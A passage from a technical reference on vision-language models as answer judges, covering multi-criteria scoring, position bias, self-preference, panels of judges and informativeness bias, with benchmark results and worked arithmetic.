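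In one open-ended example, a model has to narrate a comic panel for blind listeners. Answer A follows the instructions closely. Answer B describes more of the picture but invents the colours of the characters' shirts. The table compares the human choices with those of two imaginary judges.

| | Completeness | Visual grounding | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | A | B | A |
| Judge 1 | A | A | A |
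| Judge 2 | A | B | B |

Both judges are right on two of the three criteria, but three stricter measures show how they differ:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge is right on every criterion. Both judges fail here.
- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicted answer pairs on which the judge also switches between answers on criteria where people did. Judge 2 passes, even though one of its choices is wrong, and Judge 1 fails.
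- Conflict matching takes every two criteria on which people preferred different answers and counts how often the judge gets both right. Here, visual grounding conflicts with completeness and with factuality. Judge 2 resolves one of these two conflicts and Judge 1 resolves neither.

The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on every criterion for 32.8% of the open-ended pairs and 53.2% of the reasoning pairs. These figures are low largely because one wrong criterion makes the whole pair count as wrong. On a single open-ended criterion, o4-mini was right 69.7% of the time, and each pair has 3.3 criteria on average. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of pairs, close to the actual 32.8%. Its conflict-matching scores were 43.1% for open-ended pairs and 65.8% for reasoning pairs, compared with 25% for guessing at random on each criterion.

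Training a judge on overall preferences can make it less responsive to individual criteria. UnifiedReward-7B, which was trained this way, chose the same answer on every criterion in 83.5% of the open-ended pairs where human choices conflicted, compared with 64% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it is built on. Giving a judge like UnifiedReward-7B a list of medical criteria may therefore have little effect on its choices.

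Judges are also much more accurate on some criteria than others. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o identified the more concise answer 84.4% of the time but the more factual one only 55.2% of the time. Multi-Crit cannot show how often such errors would lead a judge to choose a wrong final answer, because Xiong and colleagues used only reasoning pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong.

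### Removing the criterion from the question

If a judge follows a named criterion, removing the criterion should change its choices. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VisionQ*, using pictures instead of written answers. They took outputs of competing computer-vision methods, such as depth maps and edited photographs, from the comparison figures of published papers. Each of their 309 questions shows two to four outputs and asks which is best on a criterion such as sharpness or completeness of shape. An answer counts as correct if it matches the winner claimed in the source paper.

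Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 21 judges, chose the papers' claimed winner 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. Two human raters who did not know the claims chose it about as often, 62.5% and 68.2% of the time on the 88 questions that both answered.

Vu and colleagues then replaced the criterion with a general question about which output was better overall. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 8.7 percentage points across six judges, which kept 86% to 97% of their original accuracy. The judges may have been ignoring the criterion when it was given, but the claimed winner was also always the paper's own method or a variant of it, and a newer method may well look better in every respect. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger test would use outputs that win on different criteria, as the answers in Multi-Crit do.

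They also trained a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, on 2,687 similar questions. Its accuracy on 538 questions from papers outside the training set rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Neither the original nor the trained model lost accuracy when the criterion was removed, so the training improved the model's choices without making it depend more on the criterion.

### Averaging criteria or putting correctness first

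As with the potato leaf, an answer with the wrong diagnosis can outscore a correct one on the other criteria, even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. Suppose a wrist X-ray shows a fractured scaphoid, a small bone near the thumb. One answer reads only "Scaphoid fracture." The other diagnoses a sprain and gives a full plan for rest, pain relief and follow-up. These invented marks use five equally weighted criteria.

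| Criterion | Fracture (right) | Sprain (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Relevance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Practical advice | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The sprain answer wins, although its advice is for the wrong injury. Under a correctness-first rule, which uses the other criteria only to break ties in accuracy, the fracture answer wins by 1 to 0.

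Giving accuracy more weight is a compromise between the two rules. Let w be the weight of accuracy, and let D be the wrong answer's average lead on the other criteria. If the right answer earns 1 for accuracy and the wrong one 0, the wrong answer wins when

(1 − w)D > w, or D > w/(1 − w).

With five equally weighted criteria, w is 0.2, so a wrong answer wins if its average lead on the other four is above 0.25. The sprain wins with a lead of 0.45. The right answer is guaranteed to win, whatever its other marks, only if correctness has a weight above one half.

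Correctness first works only as well as the judge can recognise correctness. Suppose the judge gives the accuracy mark to the right member of a discordant pair with probability r, whatever the other marks are. Then q = r under the correctness-first rule. Under averaging with five equal criteria, a lead above 0.25 on the other four settles the result, even if the accuracy mark goes the other way. Let h be the share of discordant pairs in which the wrong answer has such a lead, and k the share in which the right answer has one. The accuracy mark decides the remaining pairs, so

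q = k + (1 − h − k)r.

With r = 0.6, h = 0.3 and k = 0.2, averaging gives a q of 0.5, worse than the 0.6 from putting correctness first. With h = 0.1 and k = 0.3, it gives 0.66, which is better. In general, averaging is better only when k/(h + k) is greater than r, meaning that detail and presentation must point to the right answer more reliably than the judge's accuracy marks do. This is possible with a weak judge. In Med-RewardBench, most models agreed with the doctors on accuracy only about 55% of the time.

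A better accuracy check would help under either rule. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) had a judge describe the image, list the claims in each answer and check them against its description before applying any criteria. On 500 pairs of answers to visual reasoning questions, these steps raised an untrained open model's share of correct choices from 53.4% to 55.1%, a gain of about eight pairs. Accuracy was only one of the seven criteria the judge then applied, which also included completeness, clarity and depth.

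### Choosing the criteria for each question

A fixed list can include criteria that hardly matter for a particular question. Counting matters for a question about pizza slices, for example, but not for one about the mood of a photograph. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built VL-MDR, a scoring model that selects three of 21 criteria for each question. The criteria include object counting, object location, diagram reasoning and harmful content. VL-MDR chooses and weights them using only the image and the question, so an answer cannot influence the standards that apply to it. It then scores each answer separately:

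R = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + α₃s₃,

where each score s lies between 0 and 1 and the weights α add up to 1. The answer with the higher R wins.

Chen and colleagues trained several versions on the same 200,000 answer pairs to find out which parts of the design helped. They tested each one on VL-RewardBench, a general benchmark of 1,247 pairs with known preferences.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.6 |
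| Seven broad criteria, with selection | 67.1 |
| 21 criteria, with selection but no preference labels for each criterion | 68.7 |
| 21 criteria, without selection | 69.8 |
| 21 criteria, with three selected | 70.8 |

Selecting criteria for each question raised accuracy by only one point, or about 13 pairs. Splitting the score into several parts raised it by 4.2 points, even without labels showing which answer was better on each criterion, and adding those labels raised it by another 2.1.

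VL-MDR still averages its scores, so an answer with a wrong count can win if its scores on the other two criteria outweigh the error. Choosing criteria for each question makes this less likely only if the model gives enough weight to the skill that determines the correct answer.

### How accurate the best judges are

Three benchmarks measure judges on general image-question pairs. About 60% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench test for hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support. The first Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 public pairs in six areas. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists these as general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) added harder tasks, most of which involve generated images. Its 1,000 visual reasoning pairs are the closest to the questions in this reference.

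The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash means that the three comparisons, by Chen, Hu and Kumar and their colleagues, contain no score for that entry.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench, all | Multimodal RewardBench, visual questions | Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 70.8 | 87.2 | 51.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 71.9 | 86.8 | – |
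| VL-MDR | 73.1 | 69.0 | 84.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 70.2 |
| MJ1 | – | – | – | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 79.5 |

VL-MDR's lead on VL-RewardBench may partly come from training on data that overlaps with the benchmark. One of its seven training data sources is RLAIF-V, a common training dataset. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 326 of the benchmark's pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the other 921 pairs.

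Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90% on the second Multimodal RewardBench, more than ten points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning. Part of this gap comes from how they selected the pairs. In the reasoning task, the preferred answer had to be correct, and all three annotators had to find its reasoning free of major errors. The rejected answer was either wrong or unanimously judged to be badly reasoned. This selection excluded cases that divided the annotators, so people would probably agree less often on ordinary questions. The gap may also be smaller now, since Google has released newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led VisionQ.

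GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on the pairs it compared. It chose correctly on 87% of the visual questions in the first Multimodal RewardBench, but on 52% of the reasoning pairs in the second. Some of the difficulty comes from the judges' preference for answers that contain images, such as a sketch made while solving the problem. When one reasoning answer included an image and the other was text only, judges were 28 to 49 percentage points more accurate if people had preferred the answer with the image than if they had preferred the text-only one.

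Hu and colleagues also found that judges agreed with people up to 12 points less often when both answers came from the same model. Choosing between two such answers demands less of the judge, but they are also harder to tell apart.

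## The effect of answer order and of who wrote the answer

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) measured position bias and self-preference in seven vision-language judges, using answers meant for blind and low-vision people, who often cannot check an answer against the scene. GPT-5.4, the best of the seven at diagnosing faults, chose a sound answer over a faulty one, whichever came first, for 65.4% of pairs. The weakest judge did so for 22.7%. When GPT-5.4 compared its own answer with the dataset's, it chose its own in both orders 94.2% of the time.

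### Pairs that isolate order, length and authorship

The questions come from three collections of short videos, showing outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Each of the 10,595 questions has a gold answer, which is the dataset's own answer and serves as the correct one. Zhao and colleagues paired it with a second answer in three ways:

- For order, the second answer is a copy of the gold answer with one fault added, such as a wrong position or a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the faults. In an audit of 200 altered answers, two of the researchers found the intended fault in 94.8%.
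- For length, it is a copy with redundant text, which has the same meaning but is 114 to 138 characters longer.
- For authorship, it is the judge's own answer to the same question.

Each judge sees every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and replies "A", "B" or "Tie". If it replies "A" both times, it has chosen a different answer each time. Zhao and colleagues therefore report how often a judge makes each of four choices in both orders: the gold answer, the other answer, whichever answer came first, and whichever came second. Pairs with a "Tie" in either order are not counted in any of these rates, so the rates may not add up to 100%.

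The table shows the main rates in per cent. Every column counts only choices that a judge made in both orders.

| Judge | Order pairs: gold | Order pairs: first place | Order pairs: second place | Length pairs: longer | Authorship pairs: gold | Authorship pairs: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 10.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 73.3 |
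| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 67.1 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 34.8 | 17.4 | 13.2 | 80.3 | 13.4 | 70.7 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 32.0 | 21.3 | 19.3 | 52.5 | 8.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5 | 2.3 | 50.5 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 87.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 22.7 | 11.1 | 51.6 | 19.2 | 39.0 | 14.8 |

The direction of position bias depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 tended to favour the answer shown first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the one shown second. When pairs were shown in both orders, Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B chose the second answer both times for about half of them. A program therefore cannot correct for position bias by assuming that judges favour the first answer, even though most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 did.

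The gold rate for order pairs looks worse than it is, because a judge must choose the gold answer in both orders. A judge that tossed a coin each time would do so for only 25% of pairs. Because these pairs are discordant by design, the table also gives a minimum for q when a judge sees each pair in one random order. This minimum is the gold rate plus half the sum of the two place rates, since a judge that always picks the same place is right in one of the two orders. q is at least 72% for GPT-5.4, 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Kimi-VL-A3B. The true values may be somewhat higher, because a judge that chose the gold answer in one order and "Tie" in the other was also right once.

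Some benchmarks measure position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original and the reversed order. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language judges. This measure can miss even an extreme bias. If the right answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer will score 50% in both orders, so the difference will be zero. Counting verdicts pair by pair, as VIABLE does, avoids this problem.

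### Judging both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and accept the verdict only if it is the same both times. Suppose a judge compares 100 discordant pairs this way. It is right in both orders on 55 pairs, wrong in both on 20, and changes its choice with the order on the other 25.

If the program uses one order, chosen at random, the judge will be right on all of the 55 pairs and, on average, half of the 25, for an accuracy of 67.5%. If the program uses both orders, it can accept the verdict on 75 pairs but still has to choose an answer for the other 25. Choosing by coin toss gets half of those right on average, so accuracy is again 67.5%, with twice as many calls to the judge.

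| How the program settles the 25 reversed pairs | Right answers per 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| It uses one order, chosen at random | 67.5 |
| It uses both orders and a coin toss | 67.5 |
| It uses both orders and a rule that is right two thirds of the time | 71.7 |
| It uses both orders and a rule that is right 80% of the time | 75 |
| It uses both orders and a perfect rule | 80 |
| It returns no answer, which counts as wrong | 55 |

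The judge is right on 73.3% of the 75 pairs where it picks the same answer in both orders. This is higher than the 67.5% for all pairs only because it leaves out the hardest ones. Judging both orders identifies the pairs on which the judge is unreliable, but accuracy rises only if the program then decides those pairs by a method that does better than chance.

A simple rule for the reversed pairs is to use the better model's answer. In the first section's example, model A was right on two thirds of the discordant pairs. If A is right on the same share of the reversed pairs, using its answers for them raises accuracy to 71.7% without another model call. The share could be lower, though, so it needs checking on questions with known answers.

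The two-order rule also cannot find errors that the judge makes in both orders, so the 20 pairs with such errors stay wrong in every row. Most errors from other biases are of this kind. For example, MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the longer answer in both orders for 80.3% of VIABLE's length pairs, and the rule would accept those verdicts as reliable.

In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) report the same quantities for real judges. They use "pair accuracy" for the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. On VL-RewardBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a pair accuracy of 52.9% and reversed its choice on 19.9% of pairs. Adding half of the reversals to the pair accuracy gives 62.9%, which matches its measured accuracy in a single order. It was wrong in both orders on the remaining 27.2%, so even a rule that picked the right answer for every reversed pair could not have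 raised its accuracy above 72.8%.

Jwa and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 judge only the reversed pairs again, with a new prompt for each pair. GPT-4.1 wrote these prompts itself from a set of general instructions, which it revised after every four pairs using its own comments on its earlier verdicts. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, so GPT-4.1 must have judged about 74% of the reversed pairs correctly. The whole procedure processed 3.9 times as much text as a single judgment. Taking a majority of five verdicts from the original prompt processed five times as much text as a single judgment and left accuracy at 62.7%.

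Their largest gain, a rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the same benchmark from 47.3% to 70.3%, is harder to interpret. Its pair accuracy was 32.7% and its verdicts disagreed on 51.0% of pairs, so if it had always chosen one of the two answers, its accuracy in a single order would have been about 58%, not 47.3%. It probably often gave a tie or an invalid reply, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

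### Why some choices reverse

Repeating a prompt is a poor test for position bias because a biased judge can give the same biased verdict each time. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, one judge, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images swapped places but only 10.5% when it received the same prompt again.

A simple model explains which verdicts reverse. Let d be the judge's lead for the right answer when place has no effect, with a negative d if it leans towards the wrong one. Let p be a bonus that the judge adds to whichever answer comes first. The right answer's lead is then

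d + p when it comes first, and d − p when it comes second.

If d is greater than p, the judge is right in both orders, and if d is below −p, it is wrong in both. In between, the bonus determines the choice, so swapping the order reverses it. A reversal therefore means that the judge's preference between the two answers is weak relative to its bias.

If the judge gives marks, the program can recover this leaning by averaging each answer's marks over the two orders. Suppose the right answer gets 8 and the wrong one 6 when the right one comes first, and the right answer gets 6.5 and the wrong one 7.5 when the order is swapped. The two verdicts disagree, but the right answer has the higher average, 7.25 against 6.75, because each answer gets the bonus for coming first once. This works better than a coin toss only if the judge's weak leanings are right more than half the time.

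*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a similar form of averaging on judges that choose a score from a list and tend to favour scores in certain positions. Each method used ten judgments per item. In 8 of 12 cases, varying the list order evenly gave better agreement with human ratings than repeating one order, and in no case was it detectably worse. The gains came from the judges with the strongest bias. For the others, balancing the order removed the bias but did not clearly improve agreement.

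### A comparison of remedies

The two-order rule can appear to work or fail depending on how it handles disagreements. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine remedies for bias on five judges, using text-only questions from two public tests. Its version of the two-order rule returns a tie when the verdicts disagree. In MT-Bench, which contains chatbot replies labelled with human preferences, a tie is correct if the human label is also a tie. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially attractive, so a tie is always wrong. The table shows the percentage agreement with the labels.

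| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

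Judging both orders helped every judge a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. The losses follow the pattern in the worked example, where counting reversals as wrong lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 55%, a loss equal to half the share of reversed pairs. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points means it was right in only one of the two orders on about 22% of LLMBar pairs. Choosing at random on those pairs would have recovered the loss, on average.

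A visual question with one right and one wrong candidate is more like LLMBar than MT-Bench, because a tie is never the correct result. On LLMBar, the better remedy was to have the judge reason step by step before its verdict, which takes a single call. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 13 points and didn't lower any judge's agreement. On MT-Bench, combining this reasoning with a list of criteria and judging the answers in both orders worked best, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement to 71.0%. But the same combination lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

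Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. He measured it on pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily recognise a tie. The scores on LLMBar show that order still mattered when the answers differed.

### What a preference for one's own answer can mean

GPT-5.4's strong preference for its own answers in VIABLE may not be a bias, because Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the gold answers were better. In the hand-object collection, a vision-language model wrote the gold answers. GPT-5.4's answers may often have been more useful, or they may have been more detailed, and many judges favor detail whether or not it is accurate.

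The other judges' results don't show whether judges favor answers because they wrote them. Kimi-VL-A3B chose the gold answer more often than its own, as one would expect from a weak model that correctly rates its own answers as worse. But Qwen3-VL-8B, which identified only 24.6% of single faults, chose its own answer almost as often as GPT-5.4 chose its own. A useful control would be to have GPT-5.4 choose between the gold answer and one by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If it still rejected the gold answer about 94% of the time, its choices would have little to do with who wrote the answer.

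### Twelve models scoring one another

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate favouritism from quality by having many models judge the same text. Twelve vision-language models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. All twelve then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human captions as references and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

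The average scores form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. The raw figures are not comparable, because some judges are lenient and some writers are good. With references, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Molmo gave 0.49. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardised the table in two steps:

1. Within each judge's column, they subtracted the judge's average and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores vary. This removes differences in leniency.
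2. Within each writer's row, they did the same with the results of the first step. This removes differences in the quality of the writers, as the twelve judges together see it.

A model's self-preference score is the final value where its row and column meet. Suppose that, after the first step, a model's score for its own captions is 1.0, and three other judges' scores for them are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. The row's average is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.37, so the self-preference score is (1.0 − 0.4)/0.37, or about 1.6. A positive score means the model rates its own captions higher, relative to other writers' captions, than the judges do on average.

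All twelve scores were positive, both with and without references. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 trials. Judges are usually used without references, and in that condition the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mentioned beehives and a beekeeper, although the photograph showed neither. Most judges scored the caption below their own averages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks.

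Some models also favoured answers from related models. Four of the twelve use language models from the Qwen family, and 9 of the 12 scores that they gave one another were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had more positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One of the two reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector, the component that passes image information to the language model, and some of its training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but shared parts can't be confirmed or ruled out as the reason because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's design or training data.

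### What the standardised scores assume

The method measures quality by the judges' shared opinion, so it will overrate long captions if all twelve judges do, and it will count a model's higher scores for its own captions as bias even when they reflect a real merit that the other judges miss. It also cannot distinguish a model's preference for its own captions from an unusual preference for some feature they contain. A model that gives more weight to background detail than the others do, and therefore writes captions full of it, will get a high self-preference score even if it would rate another model's detailed captions just as highly.

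The scores also don't measure how many marks a model adds to its own captions. The second step divides by the variation within a row, so a tiny difference can produce a large score if the other judges agree closely. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is the square root of 11, about 3.3. A model would reach it if the other eleven judges all gave its captions the same standardised score and it gave them a slightly higher one. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.03 shows that it was the clear outlier among the judges of its captions, but not that its bias was large.

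*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had open vision-language models grade conversations about scenes, including their own. After adjusting for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, it found that every model favoured its own conversations, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model.

Not all judges favour their own answers, however. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that text-only judges gave their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts. The self-ratings ranged from 90% higher than the other judges' ratings for glm-4-flash to 38% lower for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also had one of the lowest self-preference scores with references in the caption experiment.

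Captions are also an imperfect substitute for answers to questions. An image has no single correct caption, so a judge's preferences can affect its choice more than they can when the answers are "six" and "eight". Koyama and colleagues state that their findings do not directly demonstrate the same bias in visual question answering.

### A panel of judges

To reduce the bias, Koyama and colleagues combined several judges into a panel called Pomms. They weighted each judge's score using 26,382 captions with human ratings. Their preferred panel has five members: GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. InternVL2.5-8B gave its own captions a standardised score of 3.03, while the panel gave them 0.34. GPT-4o gave its own captions 1.08, while the panel gave them 0.23.

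Much of this improvement comes from how it was measured. The standardised score measures how far a judge is from the average of the judges, and a panel that averages five of them will nearly always be closer to that average than a single member. Agreement with people is a more independent test, and the panel made little difference to it. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, rose from 56.1 with GPT-4o alone to 56.4 with the panel on the Nebula dataset, and fell from 61.5 to 59.0 on Flickr8k-Expert. A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B did better than GPT-4o alone on both datasets, with 56.6 and 62.7.

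A panel of judges can cancel only the preferences that its members don't share. Zhang and colleagues warn in *UDA* that if most judges favour long answers, their consensus will too. The same applies to family preference. Three judges built on Qwen models may outvote the rest of the panel in favour of an answer written by a fourth Qwen-based model.

### Familiar text or better answers

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges give higher scores to text they assign a high probability. A text has low perplexity when a model assigns high probability, on average, to each piece of it given what comes before. A model's own answers naturally have low perplexity, so a judge that rewards likely text will favour them even if it doesn't identify them as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that text-only judges favoured low-perplexity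 answers whether or not they had written them. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the same tendency explains their results with captions.

A preference for familiar text would also explain why judges favor answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges assigned each token an average probability of about 0.50 when the writer came from their own family and 0.25 when it did not. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured effect of family by 61%. But familiar text may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes some legitimate preference too.

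Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares only outputs to which a judge assigned high probability. The measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. It was 1.88 among programming outputs that the judge could recognise as its own.

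The rival explanation is that a better model chooses its own answers more often because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where every answer could be checked. Eleven text-only models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately and chose their own answers more often. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on discordant pairs from the mathematics test, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

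But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Both findings can be true because a strong model is usually right when the two answers differ. Choosing its own answer is therefore correct in most cases, even though it leaves most of the model's errors uncorrected.

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it believes that answer is correct, so even an 86% rate does not prove favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer over the correct one just as often, authorship makes no difference. Across 16 text-only models and nine datasets, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the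 measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

Some favouritism remained, and it increased with model size on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. The Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters or fewer showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points for the seven-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion one and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after long reasoning, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning reduced the excess.

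### When the judge wrote one of the candidates

For accuracy, it makes no difference whether a judge keeps its own wrong answer out of favouritism or ignorance. Let u be the probability that it chooses its own answer when only that answer is right, and h the probability that it does so when only the other answer is right. In the first section's example, only model A is right on 20 questions in a hundred, and only model B is right on 10. If A is also the judge, the number of correct choices on these 30 questions is

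20u + 10(1 − h).

Always using A's answer gives 20. If h is 0.86, as it is for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, judging corrects at most 1.4 of A's errors per hundred questions, so it helps only if u is above 0.93. If h is 0.73, u must be above about 0.87.

The result is much worse if the weaker model, B, is the judge. B would then choose correctly on 10u + 20(1 − h) questions. With h at 0.86, this is at most 12.8 of the 30, so the system's accuracy would be at most 52.8%, compared with 60% for A alone.

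The best choice of judge depends on why models favor their own answers. If familiarity is the cause, a judge from outside both families should choose better than an equally capable judge that wrote one of the answers. If strong models favor their own answers mostly because those answers are better, a less capable outside judge could lower accuracy. For example, if A judges with u at 0.97 and h at 0.86, it makes 20.8 correct choices out of 30, while a neutral judge that is right on 65% of the pairs makes 19.5. If a judge favors its own wrong answers because it repeats the mistakes that produced them, it is most important that the outside judge makes different mistakes. A neutral judge that misreads the photograph in the same way as A will also choose A's wrong answer.

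The judge's prompt should not name the writers of the answers, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that such labels can shift scores in either direction. A judge's familiarity with a model's writing is less of a problem when both candidates come from the same model, as in the crop disease system. Any familiarity GPT-5 had with GPT-5-Nano's writing would have applied to both answers, so it gave neither an obvious advantage.

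## Detailed answers that contradict the image

Some judges choose the more detailed of two answers even when the image contradicts it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues named this "informativeness bias" in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* and measured it by comparing judges' choices with people's. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more detailed answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less detailed one.

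### A park with no visible name

In the main example from Zou and colleagues, the question asks for the name of a park, and the photograph shows a bench. According to answer A, the name is not visible. Answer B gives a name and falsely places it on the bench. People preferred A, but the judge chose B. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that nothing in the photograph indicated the park's name.

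The wording of judging prompts may contribute to such mistakes. A typical prompt asks the judge to consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. The judge can assess all of these except accuracy without the image, so a wrong answer can win on every other criterion, as with the scaphoid fracture. For example, an answer that supplies a name looks more helpful than one that declines to.

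Zou and colleagues show several more cases in which a judge's choice contradicts its own answer to the question. In one, a judge preferred a caption that mentioned a silver laptop, although it had described the laptop as black. They write that judges often answer correctly in such cases but do not report a rate.

### How much the image adds

A judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with human preferences, and its image reliance score is its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. Zou and colleagues measured this score on VL-RewardBench and on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 pairs of answers to questions and instructions about images. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Across six judges, the largest loss on either benchmark was 4.0 points, and two judges did slightly better on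 MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

A judge that uses the image can still get a low score if the text alone usually reveals which answer people preferred, because the image then adds little. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, avoided this problem by keeping the text fixed and editing the image so that a false claim became true. They measured how often the verdict changed, then subtracted how often it changed when they only re-encoded the image. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 on this measure, and one whose verdict always follows the edit scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.43 across four datasets, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.70. These figures may be too low, because a judge that uses the image can still miss a small edit.

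GPT-4o therefore does use images to some extent. Its low reliance score on preference pairs may mean that it often chooses between answers based on how detailed they are rather than on the image.

### Pairs in which detail misleads

To measure informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues first had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair. They gave it the question and the answers but not the image, and instructed it to ignore correctness. Human raters did the same task for 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them.

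They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more detailed answer. The bias is the judge's agreement with people on the pairs where they had, minus its agreement on the pairs where they preferred the other answer and detail is therefore misleading. It is 0 for a judge that does equally well on both groups and 100 for one that always picks the more detailed answer. These are the results for MLLM-as-a-Judge.

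| Judge | Agreement when detail points the right way (%) | Agreement when detail misleads (%) | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
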